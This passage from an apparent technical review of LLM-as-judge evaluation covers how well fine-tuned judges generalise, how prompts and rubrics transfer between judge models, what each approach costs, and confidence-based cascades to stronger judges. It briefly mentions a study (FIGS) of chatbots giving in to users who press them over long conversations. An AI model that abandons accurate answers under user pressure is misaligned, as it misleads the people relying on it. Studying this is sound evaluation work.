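| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
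| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Prometheus is the extreme case: it did much better than GPT-4 on its own test, but on JudgeLM's test it picked the better of two responses only 24.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The unfamiliar format caused much of this poor result. When Huang and colleagues had Prometheus score each response separately and then compared the two scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2%, still well below GPT-3.5's.

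Performance dropped far less when the data was new but the format was familiar. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM scored within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat PandaLM by three points. Auto-J, the only one of the four judges trained on both formats, carried over best.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so only the PandaLM and Auto-J tests measure agreement with people. On those two, GPT-4 led the best trained judge by less than four points. The gap was wider on MT-Bench's longer conversations, where GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of items and the four trained judges, which had learned from single exchanges, agreed on 49% to 55%.

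The trained judges did worst on LLMBar, which tests whether judges are misled by polished writing. In its four adversarial sets, one response follows the instruction and the other does not but is more fluent or more detailed. The trained judges chose correctly in 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the judge and the set, while GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77%. Huang and colleagues did not test the same small models without judge training, so the result does not show that judge training caused the weakness. They suspect the weakness comes from learning to write fluent text in the first place.

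### Whether a trained judge is only a classifier

Huang and colleagues also tried to steer the judges with new instructions. On datasets about factual accuracy, toxicity and safety, they gave Auto-J and Prometheus either the usual prompt or one adapted to the criterion. In eight of nine comparisons, the adapted prompt lowered the judge's accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the two judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions. However, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy on safety from 71.8% to 86.9%, which does not fit this conclusion.

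Adding worked examples to the prompt did more harm. JudgeLM's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. PandaLM hardly changed, and Auto-J lost two to four points. However, examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the problem is not limited to trained judges. The loss of flexibility showed more clearly when Huang and colleagues told the judges to explain their reasons before giving a verdict. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to the output format they had learned in training, while GPT-3.5 gained about three points on one test and six on the other.

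Huang and colleagues argue from these results that fine-tuning had turned each judge into a task-specific classifier, a model that can only sort one kind of input into fixed categories. To test this, they trained three new judges on each of the four datasets. The first was Vicuna 7B, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a layer that could only return a label or score. The third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of Vicuna's size.

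All three models did about equally well. On JudgeLM's test they scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, and on Prometheus's test their correlations were 0.826, 0.846 and 0.835. DeBERTa fell far behind only on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the inputs were too long for it. On Prometheus's test, the three models' scores correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

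The experiment shows that a model can do well on these tests without being able to follow instructions, so a high in-domain score is weak evidence that a judge will work on other tasks or formats. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning always destroys flexibility. Models that learn the same labels well will give similar answers, and each of these judges had seen only one kind of task in a fixed prompt template. Huang and colleagues also blame this narrow training, and propose using such judges alongside GPT-4, which would handle the least certain cases.

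### Training on more formats and tasks

If narrow training caused the failures, broader training should reduce them. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) set out to build one judge for both formats. They started with the first Prometheus's training data, which had five responses to each instruction, and formed all ten possible pairs of those responses. This gave 200,000 comparisons, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each. Each comparison also came with one of 1,000 criteria, and the judge had to choose the response that better met that criterion.

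Instead of training one model on everything, the team trained one copy on scores and another on comparisons, then merged their weights:

θ = αθₛ + (1 − α)θₚ

Here θₛ holds the weights of the copy trained on scores, θₚ holds those of the copy trained on pairs, and α sets how much each contributes. Kim and colleagues chose a variant of this average that first drops a random share of each copy's changes and scales up the rest. They report that merged judges did better than judges trained on one format or on both together.

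Comparing the judge with its base model, Mistral 7B, is the fairest way to see what the training added. All the labels in the table come from people.

| Test | Mistral 7B, prompted | Prometheus 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| FLASK (scores on 12 rubrics, Pearson correlation) | 0.377 | 0.545 |
| HHH Alignment (helpful, honest and harmless responses, %) | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| MT-Bench, without ties (%) | 63.8 | 70.8 |
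| Auto-J's test, without ties (%) | 60.9 | 75.1 |
| MT-Bench, with ties (%) | 53.8 | 50.5 |

Training helped on four of the five measures, which used data from outside the training collection and covered both formats. The exception was MT-Bench with ties, where the judges scored each response separately and equal scores counted as a tie. On FLASK, GPT-4 was still well ahead of Prometheus 2, at 0.679. On Prometheus 2's in-domain test, Prometheus 2 led GPT-4 by 0.882 to 0.753, so an in-domain comparison again made the trained judge look better than it did on outside data.

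Researchers at Google trained FLAMe, a family of judge models published in 2024, on a broader set of human evaluations that covered many kinds of task. The soft prompts that Janusko and colleagues trained on shopping conversations also carried over to the short texts in ToxiGen.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several trained judges on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 difficult pairs whose makers looked for responses with misleading surface features. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, scored 61.0%, about the same as a prompted GPT-5.4 (61.1%) and above a prompted GPT-OSS-120B (55.2%). Two trained judges that write out their reasoning scored below the 50% expected from guessing, with 46.0% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 and 48.6% for the rubric-writing judge of Xu and colleagues.

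Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 29 points lower on RubricBench than its 90.3% average across the categories of three older benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B, which had no special training as a judge, fell 32 points from 87.0%, so the drop reflects harder pairs rather than overfitting. At least one trained judge therefore carried over to the new pairs as well as a much larger prompted model did, which none of the four judges from 2023 did on LLMBar.

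### Responses from newer models

A judge can become outdated even when the task and format stay the same, because the models it grades improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures this using questions with known answers. Most of its results concern DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems.

The nine models that wrote the responses were sorted into two groups. The weaker group, mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and the stronger group, mostly newer, solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair held one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style. The labels therefore measure correctness rather than human preference.

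Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B, on about 70,000 pairs from one group or the other. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a combination of the two. GPT-4o wrote the example judgements. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the correct solution in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

Write A_new(J_old) for the accuracy on newer responses of a judge trained on older ones, and likewise for the other combinations. The main measures are then

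future-proofing = A_new(J_old) − A_old(J_old)

benefit of retraining = A_new(J_new) − A_new(J_old)

backward compatibility = A_old(J_new) − A_old(J_old)

The table gives accuracy in per cent on questions that the judges had not seen in training, with DPO as the training method.

| Judge trained on | Llama 8B: older responses | newer | Ministral 8B: older | newer | Mistral 24B: older | newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
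| Nothing (prompted) | 30.8 | 27.8 | 33.8 | 29.1 | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| Older responses | 39.4 | 33.9 | 56.4 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Newer responses | 39.6 | 40.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Older, then newer | 40.1 | 37.2 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 66.8 | 66.1 |

For Llama, future-proofing is 33.9 − 39.4 = −5.5 points, the benefit of retraining is 40.9 − 33.9 = 7.0 points, and backward compatibility is 39.6 − 39.4 = 0.2 points. Future-proofing was negative in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that current training does not produce judges that reliably generalise to more capable models.

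The prompted judges also lost accuracy on the newer responses, which weakens that conclusion. They lost 3.5 points on average, and the trained judges lost 3.6. Errors in the stronger models' solutions are probably harder for any judge to spot. Training on older responses did not make the drop meaningfully larger, and the trained judges still beat their prompted versions on the newer responses by 6 to 28 points.

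The benefit of retraining is better evidence that old training data hurt performance. Retraining helped in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points and by 4.1 on average. Supervised fine-tuning gained least from fresh responses. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, future-proofing losses were at most 1.8 points and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4.

Judges transferred better from newer responses to older ones than the reverse. On DeepScaleR, replacing a judge trained on older responses with one trained on newer ones changed accuracy on the older responses by between −3.3 and +2.1 points. A developer who retrains a judge on current responses can therefore use it to grade earlier models with little loss of accuracy, at least on similar questions.

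Singh and colleagues also took the DPO judges trained on older responses and trained them a little further on newer ones (last row of the table). On newer responses, the two Mistral judges were still about four points less accurate than the freshly trained ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that further training nearly removed the advantage of starting afresh. Further training did nearly close the gap between these two judges' accuracy on older and newer responses, but mainly because accuracy on the older responses fell. Only the Llama judge clearly improved on newer responses, making up about half the difference from its freshly trained counterpart.

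### Questions the judge has not seen

New questions caused larger losses than new responses did. Singh and colleagues tested judges on questions from the training set and on unseen questions, using new responses for both. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer responses with the combined method fell from 81.3% on the training questions to 71.1% on the unseen ones. Most other judges lost between two and nine points.

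Here, by contrast, the prompted versions' scores on the two sets of questions differed by at most two points, so the unfamiliar questions were not much harder, and most of the trained judges' loss must come from training. A judge trained on a problem may have memorised its answer, which helps it mark any new solution to that problem. The trained judges still did much better than the prompted ones on unfamiliar questions, but a developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will overestimate it, even if all the responses are new.

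Remembering answers matters less when the labels reflect people's taste, so these figures may not apply to human preferences. The closest evidence on preferences comes from Chi and colleagues' experiment with Arena votes, in which a judge trained on older votes still did slightly better than a prompted Gemini 3 Flash on newer models' outputs. They did not compare it with a judge trained on the newer models' outputs, so we don't know how much accuracy it lost by being trained on older votes.

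### A tuned prompt on new items and other judges

Instructions need an equally strict test, since someone who revises a prompt many times against the same labels can also overfit. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test, using models that turn database facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany. The judge scored from 1 to 5 how faithful each text was to the facts.

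The team labelled 540 texts and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt to match those labels, with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge. They then froze the prompt, labelled 108 more texts, and gave the same prompt to three other models. The table shows agreement with the human labels.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts | Exact matches, tuning (%) | Exact matches, new (%) |
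|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8 | 48.1 |

The prompt worked worst for DeepSeek, the model on which the team had tuned it. DeepSeek's kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on the new texts, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71 and the others also held up. Kochelka and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's result reflects overfitting. If so, the revisions probably corrected DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the tuning texts without improving its judgement in general, because a prompt fitted to quirks in the 540 labels should have reduced the other judges' agreement on the new texts too. Chance may also have contributed, because 108 texts are few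 and DeepSeek's exact matches fell by only seven points.

The study does not report how well any judge agreed with people before the revisions, so readers cannot tell how much the tuning helped. Its results do show that a prompt can work better with a different model than with the one used to develop it. The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues wanted to know whether models describe false information less faithfully than true information. The difference was 0.05 points on the five-point scale when Kimi was the judge and 0.18 when DeepSeek was.

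Other researchers are more cautious about moving a prompt to another model. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots give in to users who press them over a long conversation, and whether they acknowledge the users' feelings. They tuned their judge prompts for two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They warn that scores may match people's less well when another model runs the same prompts, because such prompts are sensitive to how a model follows instructions. They did not test this. To help others adapt a new judge, they released 1,000 conversations with scores from their judges. Fitting a judge to those scores would bring it closer to GLM and Gemini, and only indirectly closer to people.

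Their results also show that it is easy to mistake noisier labels for overfitting. In scoring how much responses gave in to users, GLM's weighted kappa with people fell from 0.75 on the validation set to 0.63 on a held-out test set, and Gemini's fell from 0.82 to 0.68. The validation labels were the median of three people's scores, while the test labels came from one person. Combined labels are less noisy and so easier to agree with, so we would expect some drop even if the prompt worked equally well on both sets.

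### Rubrics learned with one judge and used by another

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of moving criteria between judges. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns a bank of about 1,000 criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs in HelpSteer3. A model reads each pair and proposes criteria that separate the preferred response from the rejected one. Over three rounds, the method finds pairs it still ranks wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, and adds criteria for them.

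For a new prompt, a small network picks six criteria from the bank without seeing the responses. The judge then compares responses A and B on each criterion i. It gets zᵢ = 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes and 0 if the result is the same for both, and adds or subtracts 0.25 according to which response it thinks is better on that criterion. The final score is

F = Σ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to this prompt and wᵢ is its general importance. The method learns both from the preference pairs. A wins if F is positive.

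Sun and colleagues learned the bank and the weights with GPT-OSS-120B, froze them, and gave them to four other judges. The table shows accuracy on RubricBench in per cent.

| Judge | No rubric | Learned bank and weights | Rubric written by the judge itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 82.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 82.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.1 | 80.3 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 80.2 | 64.4 |
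| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 77.4 | 53.9 |

The other four judges, including those from different developers, each scored at least 18 points higher than with no rubric. For comparison, GPT-OSS-120B reached 83.1% with rubrics people wrote for each prompt.

The wording of the criteria accounts for only part of this. With equal weights on the six selected criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 64.3%. The method therefore combines a rubric with a fitted layer, and an evaluator who copied only the text would probably lose most of the benefit. The weights transferred well to a new judge because they describe which qualities preferred responses tend to have, and those don't depend on the judge. The correction in the earlier worked example would have failed with a new judge because it described how one particular judge used its scale.

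Smaller tests also found that rubrics carry over, with more modest gains. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which of two images people preferred. The judge agreed with people on 75.9% of pairs without a rubric and on 79.2% with rubrics it had written itself. It reached 78.3% with rubrics from GPT-5 and 77.5% with rubrics from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave about half the gain of its own rubrics.

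*EvoLM* (2026) describes a model trained to write rubrics for a very small judge, Qwen3-1.7B. A larger judge from the same family, Qwen3-8B, scored 62.4% on RewardBench 2 with these rubrics and 39.7% with rubrics from an untrained writer. OLMo-3-7B, from another family, gained only 3.4 points on that benchmark, and Mistral-7B gained 11.1 points on JudgeBench. Some of what the rubric writer learned seems specific to Qwen models.

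The new judge must also be capable enough to apply the criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used rubrics meant to tell expert human writing from a model's. Rubrics optimised for one strong judge also worked for another, but a weak judge could not tell the two apart even with optimised rubrics. The paper measured the gap between the scores for human and model writing, not agreement with people's ratings.

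Learned criteria carry over less well to new tasks than to new judges. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the bank of Sun and colleagues barely changed average accuracy on the three older benchmarks, from 87.0% to 87.2%, but results for individual categories changed much more. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 81.9% on following precise instructions, while on safety it fell from 91.4% to 82.8% in RewardBench and from 83.3% to 72.4% in RewardBench 2. HelpSteer3 covers general requests, code, science and several languages but has no separate safety category, which may explain the drop. However, on RubricBench's safety pairs, the bank raised accuracy from 60.0% to 83.8%.

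In another case, a user asked a chatbot to polish a personal statement for graduate school. One response was a revised statement and the other a list of four suggestions. With the learned bank of criteria, the judge chose the suggestions because they had a clear structure. Sun and colleagues found that the bank had no criterion for whether a response did what the user asked. A person reading the criteria can spot such a gap and write the missing criterion in a sentence, but would still need labelled pairs to set its weight.

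## What each approach costs in labels, computing and upkeep

Every approach needs some human labels, and these usually cost more than the computing. An evaluator pays for labels to adapt the judge, labels to test it, a prompt search or training run, and the staff time this takes. After that, each judgement costs money too. When the standard, the judge model or the responses change, the evaluator pays for part of the setup again.

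### Labels, training runs and prompt searches

Sahoo and colleagues timed fine-tuning and fitted layers on four datasets. The longest fine-tuning run, on 8,390 preference pairs, took 277 minutes on one A100 GPU, and fitting layers to the same pairs took 23 or 36 minutes. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, fine-tuning costs about $9 and the slower fit about $1. GPT-4 supplied the labels for that dataset. Human labels would have cost $12,585 at three minutes each and $30 an hour.

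A fitted layer therefore saves a lot of GPU time but only a few dollars. Needing fewer labels saves far more money. In tests by Cao and colleagues, reweighting did better than fine-tuning when each source had 256 labels, which would cost $384 at the same rate.

GPU timings also leave out staff time. Yang and colleagues had to build a different kind of example for each of FairJudge's three training stages, and few teams would get all of that right on the first attempt.

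Most of the cost of a prompt search comes from judge calls. For summaries, AutoCalibrate produced 60 drafts, then 24 revisions of each draft it kept. A search on that scale that keeps five drafts would produce 180 versions. Testing each version on 200 labelled pairs, in both orders, takes 72,000 calls. At $0.007 a call, that is $504, more than the 200 labels cost.

### When a self-hosted judge pays for itself

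Suppose a team can either prompt a large model hosted by another company or fine-tune a small judge and run it on a rented GPU. The small judge costs more to set up and less to use. The two bills are equal after

N = F / (c_h − c_s)

judgements, where F is the extra setup cost of the small judge, c_h is the hosted price per judgement and c_s is the self-hosted price. Real prices vary between providers and change often, so this example uses round, assumed figures:

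- The hosted model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call uses 2,000 input and 300 output tokens and so costs $0.007.
- A judgement covers one pair in both orders, which takes two calls.
- The small judge needs 160 GPU-seconds per 1,000 calls, as Sahoo and colleagues measured for pairwise judging on one dataset. The GPU costs $2 an hour, and the team pays only for the time it uses.
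- A label costs $1.50 and an hour of staff time $75.
- The hosted judge needs 200 labels and 20 hours of work, and the small judge needs 3,000 labels and 100 hours.
- Both judges agree with people well enough for the purpose. They share a test set, so its cost cancels out.

| Cost | Hosted, prompted | Self-hosted, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for adapting the judge | $300 | $4,500 |
| Prompt search or training run | $504 | $9 |
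| Staff time | $1,500 | $7,500 |
| Total setup | $2,304 | $12,009 |
| Each 1,000 pairs | $14.00 | $0.18 |
| First year, 10,000 pairs a month | $3,984 | $12,030 |
| First year, 1 million pairs a month | $170,304 | $14,142 |

The small judge costs $9,705 more to set up and saves about $0.0138 per pair, so it breaks even after about 700,000 pairs. That takes three weeks at a million pairs a month, but nearly six years at 10,000 a month, by which time the team will almost certainly have replaced the judge.

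At low volume, the small judge compares even worse with the hosted model if its GPU runs all the time. Renting the GPU costs about $1,460 a month, while the hosted model judges 10,000 pairs for $140, so the small judge never breaks even at that monthly volume. The hosted bill matches the rent only at about 104,000 pairs a month.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the hosted model's price per verdict. It rises to about 8.3 million pairs if the hosted model is a tenth of the price, and falls to about 114,000 if the model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict.

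Most of the saving per judgement comes from running a small model on one's own hardware, and a small open model costs about the same to run with or without judge training. It is therefore fairer to compare a model trained on the 3,000 labels with the same small model given good instructions or a fitted layer. Where a written guideline does nearly as well as training, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in Janusko and colleagues' toxicity test, a team can get most of the saving without most of the setup cost.

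### How decomposition multiplies the calls

A judge that compares two responses on one criterion per call, in both orders, needs 12 calls per pair for six criteria and 174 for the 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile*. When each answer is only a word or two, a call to the hosted model in the example costs little more than the $0.004 for its input. Six criteria then cost about $0.05 per pair and 87 cost about $0.70, nearly half the price of asking a person. On the small judge, 174 calls cost at most about $0.015, roughly the price of one overall verdict in both orders from the hosted model.

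Most of those attributes add little. Across the four judges that Cao and colleagues adapted in several ways, reweighting six attributes gave 70% to 87% of the improvement from reweighting all 87 attributes. But they chose the six using weights fitted to all 87, so each judge first had to answer 174 questions about every training pair, or 6.1 million in total. A team with 256 labelled pairs would need about 45,000 calls to choose attributes the same way.

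Scoring responses one at a time takes fewer judge calls than comparing them in pairs when there are many systems. Ten systems answering one prompt produce 45 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders on six criteria takes 540 calls. Scoring each of the ten responses on the same six criteria takes 60.

The judge can also assess several criteria in one call, so it reads the responses once rather than once per criterion. If the task and responses take 2,000 tokens and each criterion takes 50, judging six criteria separately, with the responses shown in both orders, uses 24,600 input tokens. Putting all six in the same prompt uses 4,600, about four fifths fewer. The difference in cost can be smaller because many providers charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next.

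Scoring several criteria in one call risks letting the answers influence one another. A judge that has rated a response clear may be more likely to rate it accurate too. The errors then become correlated, which reduces the benefit of using several criteria. A long list may also lead the judge to skip a criterion or assess it superficially. Even so, Kola and colleagues got good results on SummEval by combining scores from a single prompt. A team can check the effect on its own task by running shared and separate calls on about a hundred labelled items before choosing.

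### Sending only the hard cases to the expensive judge

A team can also use both judges. In CascadedEval, Huang and colleagues let a fine-tuned judge decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to GPT-4. They calculate confidence from the probabilities the judge gives to every possible token as it writes its judgement:

SE = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

T is the number of tokens in the judgement, and pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t. The result is an average entropy, which is close to zero when the judge puts nearly all the probability on one token. For a one-token verdict, a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06 and a split of 60% to 40% gives 0.67. Huang and colleagues then subtract the same quantity for the model the judge was before fine-tuning:

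SE-Cali = SE(fine-tuned judge) − SE(base model)

The subtraction is meant to isolate the confidence that came from judge training, since some text is predictable to any model. With these formulas a low value means high confidence, but the paper describes confident cases as having high scores, so anyone who reuses the method should check the sign.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over four test sets. The random row is the average of the two judges' accuracies, which is the accuracy expected from sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4.

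| Method | With JudgeLM 7B | With Auto-J 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned judge alone | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Random half sent to GPT-4 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Least confident half sent to GPT-4 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4 alone | 78.9 | 78.9 |

The cascade came within two points of GPT-4 with half the hosted calls, and choosing cases by confidence added about three points over choosing at random. The result also holds on the two test sets with human labels, where the cascades averaged 64.6% with JudgeLM and 67.0% with Auto-J, against 66.3% for GPT-4.

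A cascade requires the team to set up both judges, so halving the calls cuts the total bill by less than half. At the example's prices, a cascade saves about $6.80 per 1,000 pairs, so it takes about 1.8 million pairs to recover the full $12,009 cost of the trained judge.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, refined the choice of which pairs to send to a stronger judge. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,800 human preference pairs and had it estimate how far each new pair lies from its training data. The method sends pairs that are hard because they are unlike the training data to the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It does not target pairs that are hard because the responses are almost equally good, since a stronger judge may not help with those.

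On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.6%, close to the 92.3% that DeepSeek-R1 reached on all of them. On the harder RM-Bench, sending 44.1% raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, well below DeepSeek-R1's 88.1%. The method reduces computing time a little less than it reduces calls. On RewardBench, the 42.5% of calls took 55% of the time needed to send every pair, partly because DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs.

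Asking a judge model to decide when a case needs reasoning seems to work badly. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested judges that could either answer directly or reason first, which takes more computing. When the judges made that choice, they reasoned on nearly every case and saved almost no computing, so the researchers used data to learn a rule for when to reason.

### Cascades with a guarantee on human agreement

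Unlike these cascades, the one in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) guarantees a level of agreement with people that the user chooses, such as 85%. It does this by allowing the judges to give no verdict. A cheap judge evaluates each pair first and passes it to a stronger one if it is not confident enough. If the strongest judge is not confident enough either, the pair stays undecided.

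The method estimates a judge's confidence by prompting it several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the probabilities. It then uses about 500 human-labelled pairs to set each judge's confidence threshold. Starting from a very high threshold, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with people on pairs above that threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. For example, if the judge disagrees on 30 of 300 pairs, the observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. The method lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit passes the permitted rate, here 15%. Agreement on the decided pairs should then meet the target in at least 90% of repetitions with different labelled samples.

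With a target of 80% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena votes, a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decided 77.6% of pairs and agreed with people on 80.2% of those. GPT-4 alone decided all the pairs and agreed on 77.8%. The cascade's OpenAI calls cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4 alone. A cascade without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much as GPT-4, but decided only 68.3% of pairs. These costs leave out the computing for the open models.

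The savings disappear at stricter settings. With a target of 85% and five simulated people instead of one, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 verdict per pair and decided only 63.2% of pairs.

Having people label undecided pairs can cost more than all the model calls. Labeling the 22.4% that the first cascade left undecided, at the assumed $1.50 each, adds $336 per 1,000 pairs, compared with $14 for the hosted judge in the example. Leaving those pairs out is free, but a comparison of two chatbots then covers only the clearer cases, since Jung and colleagues found that people also agreed less with one another on undecided pairs.

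Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested the guarantee with newer open models and a target of 85%. One cascade met the target in about 90% of runs on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, as intended, but in only 46.9% on HH-RLHF. A second cascade met it in 37.0% of runs on HH-RLHF. They blame the assumption that higher confidence goes with higher agreement. Training a small network to rank cases by confidence raised the two HH-RLHF figures to 51.6% and 42.8%, still far below 90%.

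That explanation is probably incomplete. Because the search stops at the first threshold that fails, a poor confidence measure should in theory reduce the number of decided pairs without breaking the guarantee. Other parts of the experiment may have contributed, such as how it handled thresholds with very few labelled pairs above them. The remedy also takes a lot of computing. As Jin and colleagues define it, their network requires the judge's answer under every combination of the example preferences, or 155 prompts per pair with five examples from each of five people.

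Work on such guarantees continued in August 2026. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies a related method to conversation, where the judge can pass uncertain pairs to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases in a second way before abstaining. It needs the judge's internal probabilities and leaves subjective judgements to future work. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) warns that guaranteeing agreement with people does not guarantee that a verdict is correct.

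### Model changes and private data

When a company updates or withdraws a hosted model, the team has to test its prompt on the replacement and perhaps search for a new prompt, or refit its fitted layer. The team can reuse its old human labels, so this work mostly takes model calls and staff time.

A team that holds a judge's weights isn't forced to make these repairs, though it may still want to retrain the judge as the responses being graded improve. Running the judge locally also keeps private data in-house, whether or not the team has fine-tuned the model. A cascade keeps only part of both advantages. CascadedEval, for example, still sends half the cases to another company.

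### When people change the standard

Criteria drift, in which people revise their criteria as they grade, can also make repairs necessary. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues gave nine professionals who work with language models a tool that proposes criteria and writes several automatic checks for each one. The user marks outputs as good or bad while the tool writes the checks, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks. Participants who graded outputs before choosing any criteria still refined the criteria later, and some changed their earlier grades.

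| Approach | What a revised criterion requires |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | Edit the clause. If labels determined the wording, regrade the affected items and repeat the search. |
| Decomposition | Rewrite or add one criterion and rerun only that one. Check its weight. |
| Fitted layer | Regrade the affected items and refit. A new criterion also needs new scores from the judge. |
| Fine-tuned judge | Regrade the affected training examples and retrain, unless the judge can follow a revised rubric. |

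The last exception could matter a great deal because FairJudge takes the rubric as part of its input. A small revision to the rubric may require only a change to that text, which isn't possible with a judge trained on preferences alone.

Finding the affected labels is often the expensive part. If labels record which answer people preferred but not why, someone may have to review every pair after a change in how much length should count. Relabelling all 3,000 pairs in the example instead of 200 costs an extra $4,200, and the small judge has to evaluate another 300,000 pairs to save that much. A team that expects to revise its standard every few months should therefore compare the cost of each revision with the number of judgements it makes between revisions.

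Every approach also needs a new human-labelled test set after a revision. The old test labels follow the old standard, so a judge that has adopted the new one will seem to have become worse. The labels used to adapt the judge cannot serve as the test set, because the judge may have overfitted to them. About 100 items were often enough for the statistical test by Omar and colleagues. With three people labelling each item, that costs $450 at the assumed rate, which is more than the cost of three months of hosted judgements in the low-volume case.

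People should label the test items after the criteria have settled, and regrade the first few at the end in case their standards have changed. Anyone who uses the test set to choose among prompts needs new items for the final check.
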